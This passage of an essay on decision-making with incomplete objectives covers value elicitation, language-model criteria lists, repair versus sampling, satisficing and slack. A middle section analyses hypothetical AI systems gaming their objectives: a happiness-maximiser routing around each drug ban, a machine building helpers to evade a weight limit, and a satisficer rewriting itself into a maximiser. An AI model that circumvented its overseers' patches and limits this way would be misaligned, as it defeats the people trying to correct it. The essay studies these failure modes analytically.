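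To test remedies, the researchers asked 295 MBA students to list what mattered in an internship. The students listed 6.4 values on average, and each then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant values at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Request | Average number added | Students who added any |
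|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

The warning accounted for most of the difference. Without it, four in five students reviewed their lists and changed nothing. The students rated the values they added almost as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), though this is less convincing because they had just been warned to expect it.

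Prompting people with categories had mixed results. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 values, then added 4.5 more when they went through a set of categories, though some of that gain probably came from having a second try. MBA students who got categories at the outset wrote longer lists than those who got none (an average of 12.7 items against 9.2), but both groups omitted an average of 7.9 values from the master list.

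Giving people examples seems to have made them omit more values. Students who saw four sample values omitted an average of 10.8. The samples were the school's reputation, its ranking, the reputation of its faculty and the quality of its core marketing course. These are much alike, so a more varied set might do less harm. Memory researchers know a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

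The advice that Bond and colleagues draw from these results, together with older practice in decision analysis, comes to roughly this:

1. Write a list alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Assume that it is about half complete, and try to double it.
3. Go through broad categories, such as short-term and long-term or personal and professional.
4. Come back to the list over several days, and ask other people who face the same decision what matters to them. Read any ready-made list, such as a consumer guide, last.
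5. Ask why each item matters. The answer is often another value, and it helps to separate means from ends.
6. In a group, let everyone do this separately before the discussion, and keep the items from all the lists.

The experiments support the second step best. Returning to the list is weaker by itself, since the internship students in the 2008 study had a whole week and still missed half of their values.

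Someone who lists thirty values doesn't need to put all of them in the objective. Bond and colleagues give an example in which eight of the thirty are used to rule out clearly inferior options and five are used to formally compare the rest. The eight act as constraints if they have definite limits.

### Asking a language model for a list

For most personal decisions nobody has compiled a master list, but a language model can write one in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, the decision analyst Jay Simon (not Herbert Simon) and Siebert tested how good such lists were in 2025. They took six organisational or policy decisions for which specialists had published carefully developed lists, and asked GPT-4o Mini to write lists for the same decisions. They scored the model's lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the scores.

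The individual items were mostly fine, with a median score of 6.25 for understandability, but the median for completeness was only 2.75. The model's lists for evacuating large buildings had twenty items each, and none covered the risk to rescuers or the effect on friends and relatives. Its lists for automated driving left out speed and comfort.

Better prompting helped with other faults in the model's lists more than with omissions. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert gave the model brainstorming techniques and then had it revise its list after expert criticism. The new lists were much shorter and less repetitive, but the completeness score rose from 3 to 4 for one decision and fell from 5 to 4.5 for the other.

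Lists by specialists are a demanding standard. Keeney commented that both evacuation lists were "better than most individuals could create". GPT-4o Mini is also a small model, far behind those of late 2026. Simon and Siebert got similar results from several other models, but these are old now too, so current models may well leave out less.

Newer work doesn't settle this. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods of getting decision criteria from a language model over 75 cases. Another language model judged which method's criteria were closest to those of human annotators. With GPT-4o Mini, a single-agent method came closest in 40 cases. Prompting the model to follow the analytic hierarchy process, which weights criteria by comparing them in pairs, came closest in 13. Even the closest set could still miss many of the annotators'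 criteria.

*CritLens* (2026) presents a tool for choosing products using reviews. A language model turns a request such as "select all-in-one printers for a remote work team" into four to six main criteria, each with two to four more specific ones, and the user then checks them. The prompt requires the specific criteria to be measurable, which is sensible for printers but would exclude values that are hard to measure, such as the well-being of the website's community.

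Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list before they look at the model's, so that the model's list doesn't steer their thinking. The trouble that four sample values caused suggests this is good advice.

### Values that are hard to put into words

All these methods rely on words, but people can't always say what they like about something. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students to judge different brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups moved away from expert opinion, which here meant student evaluations of the courses. The result for the rating group is awkward for decision analysts, who often ask people to rate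 options this way. Wilson and Schooler suggest that such rating makes the options seem more alike.

But people needn't like the same jam as an expert. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore tested whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others answered questions about their studies. Each student could then take one poster home. Of the 21 students who hadn't given reasons, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

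About three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned to ask whether the students still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it. The researcher also asked how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. Students who had given reasons were less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues think it is easier to say what is good about a funny cat than what is good about a Monet. The students found twice as many reasons to like the humorous posters as to dislike them, and then rated the posters in line with their reasons. By the time of the call, the reasons had faded and their usual taste had returned.

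The experiment was small, and only eight of the students who gave reasons took a humorous poster. Wilson led both this study and the one on jam, so independent evidence would carry more weight. The effect was weaker among students who had taken more art courses, and Wilson and colleagues doubt that it would arise with can openers, because the reasons for liking one are few and easy to state.

Anyone who writes an objective from a list of reasons risks creating a proxy that favours whatever is easy to say. The estimate that half is missing doesn't account for this, because the master lists are made of words too, so they also omit values that neither the students nor the researchers could phrase.

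Many psychologists hold that people partly construct their preferences while choosing, rather than simply looking them up. The collection *The Construction of Preference* includes the poster study by Wilson and colleagues, which fits this view in that students adopted the opinions their reasons implied. But if the students' usual taste came back, something fairly stable lay underneath. Wilson and colleagues inferred that it came back by comparison with the other group, since they hadn't asked these students beforehand what they liked. To the extent that people construct their preferences, they have no complete list of values to find, and reading a master list may create some of the values they tick. The ratings five days later suggest that such values can still last.

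### Looking at concrete options

People recognise what they care about more easily than they recall it. They can recognise it on a list or in a specific option, as Dantzig's wife did with the bran. Bond and colleagues repeat Keeney's earlier advice to think about the pros and cons of specific alternatives, although their experiments didn't test it.

*Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (2025) describes a tool built around this idea. The user describes a decision and some criteria. A language model then invents concrete options meant to challenge those criteria, including borderline cases, and the user selects among them. From the selections, the tool infers up to six criteria that might explain them better, and the user can rate, remove or add to these. (Learning constraints from records of past decisions is a related technique.)

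The poster study suggests that it is better to ask the judge first whether an option is acceptable, and only then what is wrong with it. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't distort it the way explaining it does. If the judge rejects a plan and can't say why, the rejection should still count.

Thinking about options can also help people identify their values, and vice versa. Siebert and Keeney (2015) found in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* that people think of fewer than half of their options too, and that thinking about their values helps them come up with more and better ones.

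Some options are more useful than others for finding unstated values, because a plan exposes a missing value only if it does badly on that value. Dantzig needed one menu to discover the limit on salt and another to discover the limit on bran. The optimum of an incomplete objective is worth examining even if nobody would carry it out, because omitted values that compete with the stated ones are likely to be least satisfied there.

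People notice some values only after living with a choice for a while. To find these, Bond and colleagues suggest a trial if it is cheap enough, such as hiring a temporary employee or buying something with a money-back guarantee.

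## Repairing the objective or sampling from the feasible set

Even a careful search for unstated values will miss some, so the decision maker needs a procedure that works with an incomplete list. The two obvious candidates both rely on a judge.

One method is *repair*, which Dantzig used on his diet. The optimiser finds the best plan, the judge says what is wrong with it, and the decision maker adds a constraint that rules out the fault. They repeat this until the judge accepts a plan. The other method is *sampling*, in which a program draws several plans at random from the feasible set and the judge picks one.

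The case for sampling is that many of our constraints are subconscious. Nobody thinks to write down that a menu shouldn't include 200 bouillon cubes. Maximising discards these constraints by default, whereas random sampling lets everything unmentioned vary freely. Sampling also lets the judge compare several plans instead of seeing only the one with the highest score. On this view, a method that regularly produces absurd plans is the wrong way to choose something like a social policy, where no one can write down exactly what they want.

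Defenders of repair reply that randomness adds no information about unstated values. If the list leaves out salt, a sampler has no information about salt either. A judge who can reject a bad sample can also reject a bad optimum and add the missing constraint, which improves every later plan. Sampling also ignores how good the plans are, which is a serious loss when some do far more good than others. Making plans with high scores more likely would reduce that loss, but it moves us back towards maximising.

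A common method of weighted sampling draws each plan with a probability proportional to *e*^(*β* × score), where *β* sets how much the score counts. Suppose one absurd plan scores 10 and a thousand ordinary plans score 9 each. The absurd plan comes up on average once in 1,001 draws if *β* is 0, about once in 370 if *β* is 1, 13 per cent of the time if *β* is 5, and 96 per cent of the time if *β* is 10. Weighted sampling therefore approaches maximising as *β* grows, but when *β* is small it usually draws an ordinary plan because there are so many of them.

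### What repair does well

A modern computer solves a linear program the size of Dantzig's in well under a second, so another round of repair takes little more than the judge's time. Repair also works better when no plan meets every constraint, because an optimiser can still return a near miss, as with the overfull truck, while a sampler that accepts only feasible plans returns nothing.

Starting with a short list of constraints can be sensible. *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* gives the example of someone booking a flight to visit their parents for the holidays. They don't think about how to get to the airport, because several ways would do and they can sort it out later. Ignoring the easy constraints makes the search much smaller. This fails if they mistake a hard constraint for an easy one, for instance by turning up at the airport on 22 December and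 asking what flights are available.

The same post recommends using failed plans to find general constraints. Suppose we want to put something into orbit without a big rocket. We could lift it with a weather balloon or throw it off an extremely tall tower, but it would fall back down. Both plans fail because the object isn't moving sideways fast enough, and knowing that is more useful than just ruling out balloons.

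Dantzig fixed his diet model one food at a time. If, after the bouillon cubes, he had limited every food to the most a person would eat in a day, the model would not have prescribed two pounds of bran or two pounds of molasses. Early diet models often set only minimums for a few nutrients, and their solutions contained huge quantities of a few foods. Newer models set both minimums and maximums for many more nutrients, which makes the diets more varied and easier to eat.

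The judge doesn't always have to put the constraint into words. *Solve Optimization Problems with Unknown Constraint Networks* (2021) presents Learn&Optimize, a method for people who know their objective but haven't written down their constraints. It can use the Quacq algorithm, which shows the user part of a plan and asks whether it is acceptable. Showing only part of a plan narrows down the cause of a rejection. If Anne had rejected a menu that listed only bouillon cubes, she could only have been objecting to the cubes.

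### Learning constraints from data

Constraints can also come from records of what people like. The World Food Programme has a model that chooses what goes in its food baskets, where to buy the food and how to deliver it. Cheap, nutritious baskets can be unpleasant to eat, so the model includes some "unwritten rules" about palatability that its developers worked out with nutrition experts.

*Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) replaces these rules with a constraint learned from opinions of different baskets. A machine-learning model predicts how palatable a basket is, and the optimiser may choose only baskets whose predicted palatability is high enough. The chosen basket must also lie within a *trust region*, which contains mixtures of the baskets in the data and others close to them. The opinions came from a simulator, but the procedure would be the same with a survey.

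The trust region is meant to limit how much the optimiser can exploit the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts palatability well for nearly all baskets but overrates a few that are cheap but unpalatable. A random basket is unlikely to be one of those, but an optimiser that minimises cost will tend to choose one. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* that optimisers systematically exploit small errors of this kind, so their plans frequently break the true constraint. This is the optimiser's curse again, with the errors in a constraint instead of the objective.

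An earlier remedy is to train many models on different resamplings of the data and require most of them to accept the plan. This seems to help, but it offers no guarantee, and the problem gets slower to solve as the number of models grows. Ovalle and colleagues use a safety margin instead:

1. Train one model to predict the outcome, and a second to predict how large the first one's errors will be.
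2. Test both on data kept back from training, and work out how far to scale up the predicted errors so that they cover, say, 90 per cent of the actual ones.
3. Require the plan to meet the constraint even if the first model is wrong by that much. If palatability must be at least 0.5 and the margin for a basket is 0.1, its prediction must be at least 0.6.

Under their assumptions, a plan that passes the stricter test has at least a 90 per cent chance of meeting the true constraint. But the proof treats the plan as drawn from the same distribution as the data, and assumes that passing the test doesn't make the margin less reliable. Either assumption could fail, because an optimiser's plan isn't a random draw. The method consistently reached its target in their experiments, which is more reassuring than the theorem.

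The food baskets were a simple case, with 25 commodities and made-up opinions. In *Using diet optimization and machine learning* (2025), van Wonderen, Gerdessen and colleagues instead used survey records of real meals to learn which foods people eat together. Each pair of foods gets a score, and a new food fits a meal well if its scores with the other foods there have a high total. Their optimiser then replaced some foods in the recorded meals of vegetarian women, looking for substitutes that were healthier and also fitted the meal.

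Van Wonderen and colleagues compared this with the usual approach, which picks popular substitutes from the same food group. The new diets were either more nutritious or more acceptable, depending on how many food groups the usual approach distinguished. This is a modest success, and they say the substitutions still need work. The method helps because the optimiser starts from a meal somebody ate and changes only part of it, so the rest still fits preferences that nobody has written down.

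### The nearest plan that is still allowed

The main argument against repair is that blocking a bad plan tends to produce another one very like it. The Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why. If a new constraint excludes the highest-scoring plan, similar plans that scored highly for the same reason are usually still allowed. When Dantzig limited the bran in his computed diet, for example, the next solution called for molasses.

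The article is about AI systems, and its main example is an imaginary one whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it starts designing a new one. After they block all forms of drugging people, it considers paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each patch does what the programmers intended, but none changes the reason drugs score so well.

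In *Edge instantiation* (2016), the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky makes the same case about extremes by imagining a machine told to fill a cauldron with water. If more water scores higher, the machine floods the workshop. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it can still build other machines to do the carrying. Scoring any result with at least four buckets of water as 1 and everything else as 0 removes the reward for extra water, but the machine can still raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron.

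Yudkowsky distinguishes a maximiser's tendency towards extremes from ordinary ambiguity. Many things count as filling a cauldron, and one picked at random might not be what we had in mind, but random picks don't systematically tend towards extremes. This is the best answer to the complaint that randomness has no moral content. A random draw doesn't supply the missing values, but unlike a maximiser, it doesn't favour plans that sacrifice them.

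How much should this worry someone who is planning a diet or a budget? Arbital gives three conditions for the problem to recur:

- the system searches for whatever scores well, so that blocking one plan leads it to a similar one;
- there are too many similar plans for us to describe them all;
- the objective doesn't fully capture what we value.

The second condition varies most. In noughts and crosses, we can ban the centre square and check that no other square is almost the same. For his diet, Dantzig could have set a sensible maximum for each of his 500 foods, which would have ruled out absurd amounts of any one food. But he couldn't have checked which of the 124,750 pairs of foods go together. Patching the imaginary AI is harder still, because it keeps finding options that weren't there when its programmers wrote the last patch.

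Paul, a commenter on the Arbital article, agrees that maximising something with a list of penalties attached looks "totally doomed". But he takes this as a reason not to build such systems, and expects sensible people to work on other designs. The article recommends listing allowed kinds of plan instead of forbidden ones. A trust region does roughly this by confining the optimiser to plans that resemble known ones.

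### How many random plans it takes

Sampling avoids the push towards extremes, but it works only if a random feasible plan has a reasonable chance of being good. Suppose there are *k* unstated requirements, and a random feasible plan meets each with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then meets all *k* with probability *p*ᵏ. On average it takes 1/*p*ᵏ draws to find a good plan, and the chance that *n* draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)ⁿ.

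| *p* | *k* | Chance that a plan meets them all | Average number of draws | Chance of a good plan in five draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 90% | 1.1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 2.9 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 4.2% | 24 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2.8% | 35 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 0.5% |

With ten requirements, a judge needs to read only a handful of plans if *p* = 0.9, but about a thousand if *p* = 0.5, which few people would do. Sampling therefore works only when ordinary plans already satisfy most of the unstated values.

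Real requirements are rarely independent. If they tend to hold or fail together, a plan is more likely to meet all ten. In the extreme case, where every plan meets either all ten or none, the chance rises from 35 per cent to 90 per cent. If the requirements compete for the same money or time, the chance falls. When every plan fails exactly one of the ten, each requirement can still hold 90 per cent of the time, but no plan meets them all.

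A single requirement that few plans meet can also make good plans rare. Suppose nine requirements each hold with probability 0.9 and the tenth with probability 0.01. Only one plan in 258 is good. Repair helps here because the judge will see the same fault in nearly every plan. Once the decision maker states the tenth requirement as a constraint, 39 per cent of the remaining plans are good, and five draws include at least one good plan 91 per cent of the time. The two procedures therefore work well together if the decision maker uses constraints for the common faults and sampling for the rest.

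The result depends on *p*, which in turn depends on the base distribution, the distribution from which plans are drawn. Giving every feasible plan the same probability can be a poor choice, even though it sounds neutral. Nearly all menus drawn that way from Dantzig's feasible set would contain a little of all 500 foods, which is not how anyone eats.

The website from earlier started with a true value of 18, could have reached 20, and fell to 14.14 when the optimiser maximised revenue and engagement alone. Sites drawn uniformly at random from everything the resource limit allows have an average value of only 13.6, because many leave much of the resource unused. Only about one in twenty beats the existing site. Even a judge who could recognise the best of five draws would typically end up with about 17. Small random changes to the existing site would do better, because the resulting sites average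 about 18 and the judge can pick one of the improvements.

People who sample designs professionally choose the base distribution with care. To suggest structures that would stand up, Ritchie, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Design Suggestions under Tight Constraints with Gradient-based Probabilistic Programming*, wrote programs that generate random towers or slightly altered arches, then sampled only from the results that were close to balanced. The programs made each suggestion look like a tower or an arch, and the balance constraint kept it from falling over. *You-Only-Randomize-Once* (2024), a paper on generating content by computer, similarly aims for "sampling of *likely* designs" rather than finding an optimal one.

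You can use the objective and still sample by drawing plans only from the near-optimal set, as Vavrille, Truchet and Prud’homme (2021) do in *Solution Sampling with Random Table Constraints*. They list easier feedback and decision making among the reasons for wanting random solutions. But a little slack may not protect unstated values much. In the website example, a slack of 10 per cent allows at most about 3.1 each of diversity and well-being if the two are equal, compared with the 5 each that the site started with. The near-optimal set doesn't include the best site until the slack reaches 29 per cent.

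### What a judge cannot catch

Both procedures assume that the judges will notice a plan's faults, but some faults don't show in the plan. A menu can look fine but cause a deficiency years later, and a budget with a small chance of disaster can look the same as one with none. A plan may also be too long to read properly, or it may hurt people the judges know little about.

The two procedures treat these hidden faults very differently. Suppose a random plan meets each of ten independent requirements with probability 0.9, but the judge can see only nine of them. Then 90 per cent of the plans the judge accepts will still meet the tenth. The judge's selection does not improve that figure, which comes from the base distribution.

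Repairing the objective gives no such assurance. Suppose the website's judge can see diversity but not well-being. The optimiser's first site has neither, so the judge objects to the lack of diversity and the designers require at least 5 units of it. The optimiser then sets revenue and engagement to 6.12 each and leaves well-being at zero. The total is 17.25, below the 18 the site started with, but the judge sees nothing wrong and the repairs stop. Removing the visible faults may make the designers more confident in the site, even though it has lost all of its well-being.

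Sampling protects unstated values through the base distribution and the judge, and chance contributes only by not working against them. A base distribution of plans that people have lived with for years can protect values that neither the designers nor the judge could name, but one made up of plans that a program invented from scratch may not protect them at all. The judge also sees only the plans on offer, so a judge shown five acceptable plans may not realise that a much better one exists.

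## Setting the level that counts as good enough

Satisficing lies between sampling from the whole feasible set and maximising. The decision maker sets a minimum score, called the aspiration level, and then chooses on other grounds among the plans that reach it.

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), explained the idea with someone selling a house who counts any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and any price below it as unsatisfactory. Simon recognised that this makes $16,000 and $25,000 equally satisfactory, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that the seller may never have both offers to choose from, because buyers often come one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each offer before hearing the next. Another was that extra money may matter much less above a certain price, so two classes of price are a fair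 approximation. A year later he named the idea, writing that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but don't generally optimise.

### Where the level comes from

A seller who knows enough about future offers can calculate the best acceptance price. Simon showed that on any day it equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and following the best policy from the next day on.

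Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller has to sell by the fourth day. On the fourth day the seller has to take the offer that arrives, which averages $15,000. So on the third day the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. Half of that day's offers are above this, and they average $17,500, so a seller who reaches the third day can expect $16,250 on average. That is the lowest price to accept on the second day, and the same calculation gives about $16,950 for the first, so the acceptance price falls as the deadline approaches.

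Few sellers know how likely each possible offer is. Simon expected them to start with a high price, watch what buyers offer, and adjust the price until they accept an offer. More generally, he proposed that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A rising level leaves fewer satisfactory options to choose from, and a falling level makes it likely that at least one option will eventually be satisfactory. People can also keep the level where it is and look for new options. When Simon gave students and friends a problem with an option that could bring either a very large profit or ruin, they tried to invent safer options that weren't on his list.

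A fixed level can cause trouble if it is too high or too low. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a satisficing rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The rule subtracts the level from each machine's average payout, multiplies the difference by that machine's share of past plays, and picks the machine with the highest result. When every machine's average is below the level, the rule favours machines with few plays.

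Suppose one machine pays out 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. With a level of 50 per cent, only the better machine is satisfactory, and a player following the rule eventually settles on it. With a level of 30 per cent, the player can settle on the worse machine for good. With a level of 80 per cent, the player never settles, and in the long run about a third of the plays go to the worse machine. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, adjusting an unattainable level in response to the results reduced the losses.

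Simon also allowed each value to have its own level. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, but have no common unit for them. With separate levels, the person never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. Each level is then an ordinary constraint, except that the person expects to change it.

### Why people stop short of the best

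People satisfice because searching takes time or other resources, because they already have enough, or because the objective leaves out part of what they care about. These reasons lead to different levels for what counts as good enough, though they are easy to confuse.

Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game has about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than a hundred lines of play in each of the two positions he tried. *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Metapsychology's review of a collection of essays edited by the philosopher Michael Byron, gives the example of Kate, who takes one of the first satisfactory toothpastes she finds. We could also describe Kate as optimising, because she saves time and energy that she wants for other things.

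The philosopher Tucker reports a consensus that this kind of satisficing is permissible. People may choose the best option they know of if it is good enough, even though a better one may exist. The right level depends on how much effort it would take to keep searching. For a diet problem on a modern computer, further searching takes almost no effort, so this reason to satisfice has nearly disappeared.

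Sometimes the level that counts as good enough is the point where someone is reasonably content. The philosopher Michael Slote gave the example of someone who has had a good lunch and isn't hungry, but would still enjoy a free chocolate bar or soft drink from nearby. A strict maximiser would have to say it is wrong not to fetch one. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka finds this implausible, because nobody has to make a reasonably contented person more content.

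Hurka accepts this argument only for an absolute level. He doesn't find it plausible that an option is good enough because it comes close to the best available. This seems right for contentment, since someone whose options are all miserable doesn't become content by picking one within 10 per cent of the best. But slack is a comparative level of this kind, so the thought that enough is enough can't justify it.

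An incomplete objective can justify stopping short of the highest score, because doing so frees resources for the values it omits. This applies even when search is free and the decision maker would always like more of the stated value. The right level depends on how much the omitted values could gain for each point of score the decision maker gives up.

### Refusing a better option that costs nothing

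In 1984 Slote defended a more radical claim, that it can be rational to choose the worse of two known options even when the better one is no harder to get. Most philosophers who have written about this disagree.

*We Are Optimizers* describes a seller, Moe, who has five offers for his house, each 20 per cent higher than the one below. The offers all arrive at the same time, and the buyers will keep their word. Moe knows all of this and cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is $15,000, the second highest is $25,920 and the highest is $31,104. Taking the second highest would lose Moe $5,184 and gain him nothing. A popular objection to taking it is that whatever makes it a good offer makes the highest a better one.

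The objection is at least as strong in ethics, where some philosophers have proposed that an act is right if it does enough good. Ben Bradley argued in 2006 that every version of this theory he could construct lets people bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, notes that philosophers have widely rejected the theory for more than twenty years because it lets people do less good for no reason. Richard Yetter Chappell tried to rescue it by limiting how much effort morality can demand, while requiring people to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. His version no longer lets people refuse an improvement that takes no extra effort, but Slater is still not persuaded.

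When the objective is incomplete, someone who picks a lower-scoring option can defend it in a way Moe can't, by pointing out that it is worse only on what somebody stated. The $3.46 menu of corn, milk and bread is worse than the $3.15 menu on cost. But someone who likes corn and dreads ten servings of bread a day has a good reason to pay 31 cents more, even if they couldn't have said so before seeing the menus. The highest score also deserves some suspicion, because a maximiser may have reached it by sacrificing an omitted value, in which case the "better" option comes with a loss that the score doesn't show.

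The philosopher Tenenbaum defends satisficing on different grounds, for long-term actions whose ends are indeterminate. Writing a good book might be an example. It isn't clear what the best possible book would be, or that another month of work would bring the author closer to it, but the author still has to stop eventually. Tenenbaum also notes that most plausible satisficing rules permit people to forgo a known best option but don't require them to.

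The reply about unstated values fails in several situations:

- Nothing else matters, as in Moe's sale.
- The options differ only in their score. If two shops sell the same brand of bread, buying the dearer loaf doesn't protect any hidden value.
- The unstated values rise and fall with the score, so that the option with the highest score also has the most of everything else.
- The decision maker already knows what the lower-scoring option has more of, and has weighed it. The value is then no longer unstated, and a better objective would include it.

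The reply shows only that a lower-scoring plan *could* be better. A plan can also score badly and be poor in every other way, so before accepting a lower score, the judge should compare the plans and find something to prefer about the lower-scoring one, even if the judge can't explain the preference. If two plans look equally good apart from the score, and the judge has no reason to suspect a hidden fault, the higher-scoring one is the sensible choice.

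### Staying good enough when the estimates are wrong

The psychologist Barry Schwartz, with Yakov Ben-Haim and Clifford Dacso, proposed a version called *robust satisficing* in 2011. The decision maker sets a level and then chooses the option that leaves the most room for things to go worse than expected while still reaching it.

Suppose a charity expects to raise $150,000 from a gala or $120,000 from a raffle. The gala raises $4,000 less for each percentage point by which attendance falls short of the forecast, and the raffle raises $1,000 less for each point by which ticket sales fall short. If the charity needs $100,000, the gala still raises enough with a shortfall of up to 12.5 points and the raffle with one of up to 20, so the raffle is more robust. If it needs $115,000, the limits are 8.75 points for the gala and 5 for the raffle, so the gala is more robust. Which event is more robust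 therefore depends on the level, and a charity that sets it carelessly may choose the wrong one.

Robust satisficing still maximises the size of the error that a plan can survive. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has criticised Ben-Haim's method for measuring this error outwards from a best estimate. When uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be far from the truth, and a plan that survives small errors around it may fail badly under larger ones. He also argues that the method is a form of the much older rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Despite these criticisms, the method can still be useful to a charity with a decent forecast. But the calculation covers only errors in the forecast of money raised, so it leaves out any value that nobody has stated, such as the goodwill of the volunteers.

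### A level doesn't choose a plan

An aspiration level separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, but something else has to choose among the acceptable ones. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, shows why this matters, using the example of an AI system that has to reach an expected total of nine paperclips. If the system can modify itself, an easy way to reach the target is to become a paperclip maximiser, since a maximiser will do at least as well.

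A satisficer whose level is an expected total of nine paperclips has no reason to prefer a guaranteed 20 to a 90 per cent chance of an astronomical number, because both options meet the level. It needs another rule to choose between them, so a commenter was wrong to object that it would take the guaranteed 20. Armstrong later imagined a system that can meet its goal by pressing a button to make one paperclip. It would also meet the goal if it turned the universe into cream cheese before pressing the button.

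*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes systems that, in the simplest case, try to bring the expected value of some variable to a target instead of maximising it. This removes the reward for overshooting, but many plans can still meet the target exactly, and some may be very bad.

Setting levels for more values rules out some of those plans. Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a plan that does well enough on hundreds of stated values is unlikely to neglect the rest, because people's values tend to be connected. That is plausible for connected values, but setting more levels doesn't protect a value that competes with all the stated ones.

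Levels can also backfire when people apply them one step at a time instead of to whole plans. In a third commenter's example, Sally goes on a game show hoping to average at least nine paperclips. She tosses a coin, and if she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them, she gets ten. If she accepts the nine because they are satisfactory, her average is only 8.5. To average nine, she has to decide beforehand to hold out for ten.

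### How much room slack leaves

The earlier recommendation website, whose designers maximise revenue plus engagement (*A* + *B*) and forget diversity (*C*) and well-being (*D*), shows what a given amount of slack can achieve. Without slack, *A* + *B* reaches 14.14, and *C* and *D* get nothing.

Suppose the designers give up 10 per cent and accept an *A* + *B* of 12.73. With *A* and *B* at 6.36 each, their squares use 81 of the 100 units of resource. The remaining 19 units allow the 3.1 each of *C* and *D* mentioned earlier, which brings the total of all four to 18.89.

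The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of slack. The last column shows the average total if every combination of *C* and *D* that the remaining resource allows is equally likely.

| Slack | *A* + *B* | Highest possible *C* + *D* | Best total | Average total with random *C* and *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.14 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| 1% | 14.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 | 15.20 |
| 5% | 13.44 | 4.42 | 17.85 | 16.09 |
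| 10% | 12.73 | 6.16 | 18.89 | 16.43 |
| 20% | 11.31 | 8.49 | 19.80 | 16.41 |
| 29.3% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 16.00 |

A little slack makes a surprisingly large difference here. If *s* is the slack as a fraction, *A* and *B* use 100(1 − *s*)² units of resource, and the highest possible *C* + *D* is 20√(*s* − *s*²/2), or roughly 20√*s* for small *s*. The first 1 per cent of slack therefore makes room for about two units of diversity and well-being, while going from 10 to 11 per cent adds less than 0.3.

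The square root appears because the boundary of the feasible set is curved. Close to the maximum, the last bit of revenue and engagement uses a lot of resource, so giving it up frees a lot. With a straight boundary, the room freed grows only in proportion to the slack. If the limit were that *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* can be at most 20, a slack of 1 per cent would leave room for 0.2 units of *C* + *D*, and 10 per cent would leave room for 2.

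Slack allows the designers to provide *C* and *D* but doesn't guarantee that they will. A site with 6.36 each of *A* and *B* and nothing else meets the 10 per cent requirement, but its total is 12.73, which is lower than if they had maximised. If *C* and *D* are random, they add 3.70 on average, bringing the average total to 16.43. No amount of slack would raise this average above about 16.5, which is less than the site's total of 18 before anyone optimised it.

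A judge who can recognise a good site does much better. Picking the best of five random sites at 10 per cent slack gives about 17.9 on average, and a judge who could always find the best site would need a slack of only about 5.5 per cent to get back to 18. (How to choose at random above a level, without an expert judge, is a question for the next section.)

The designers can't draw up this table because they don't know what they have left out. But they can produce a few sites at 1, 5 and 10 per cent slack and show them to the judge. If the judge dislikes everything at 1 per cent and likes several sites at 5, the designers have learned roughly how much slack the omitted values require. This is Simon's adjustable aspiration level, with the judge's reactions in place of the offers for the house.

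### Slack in energy planning

Governments and grid operators plan power systems with large optimisation models, most of which minimise total cost. Researchers have measured how much the plans can change if planners accept a slightly higher cost.

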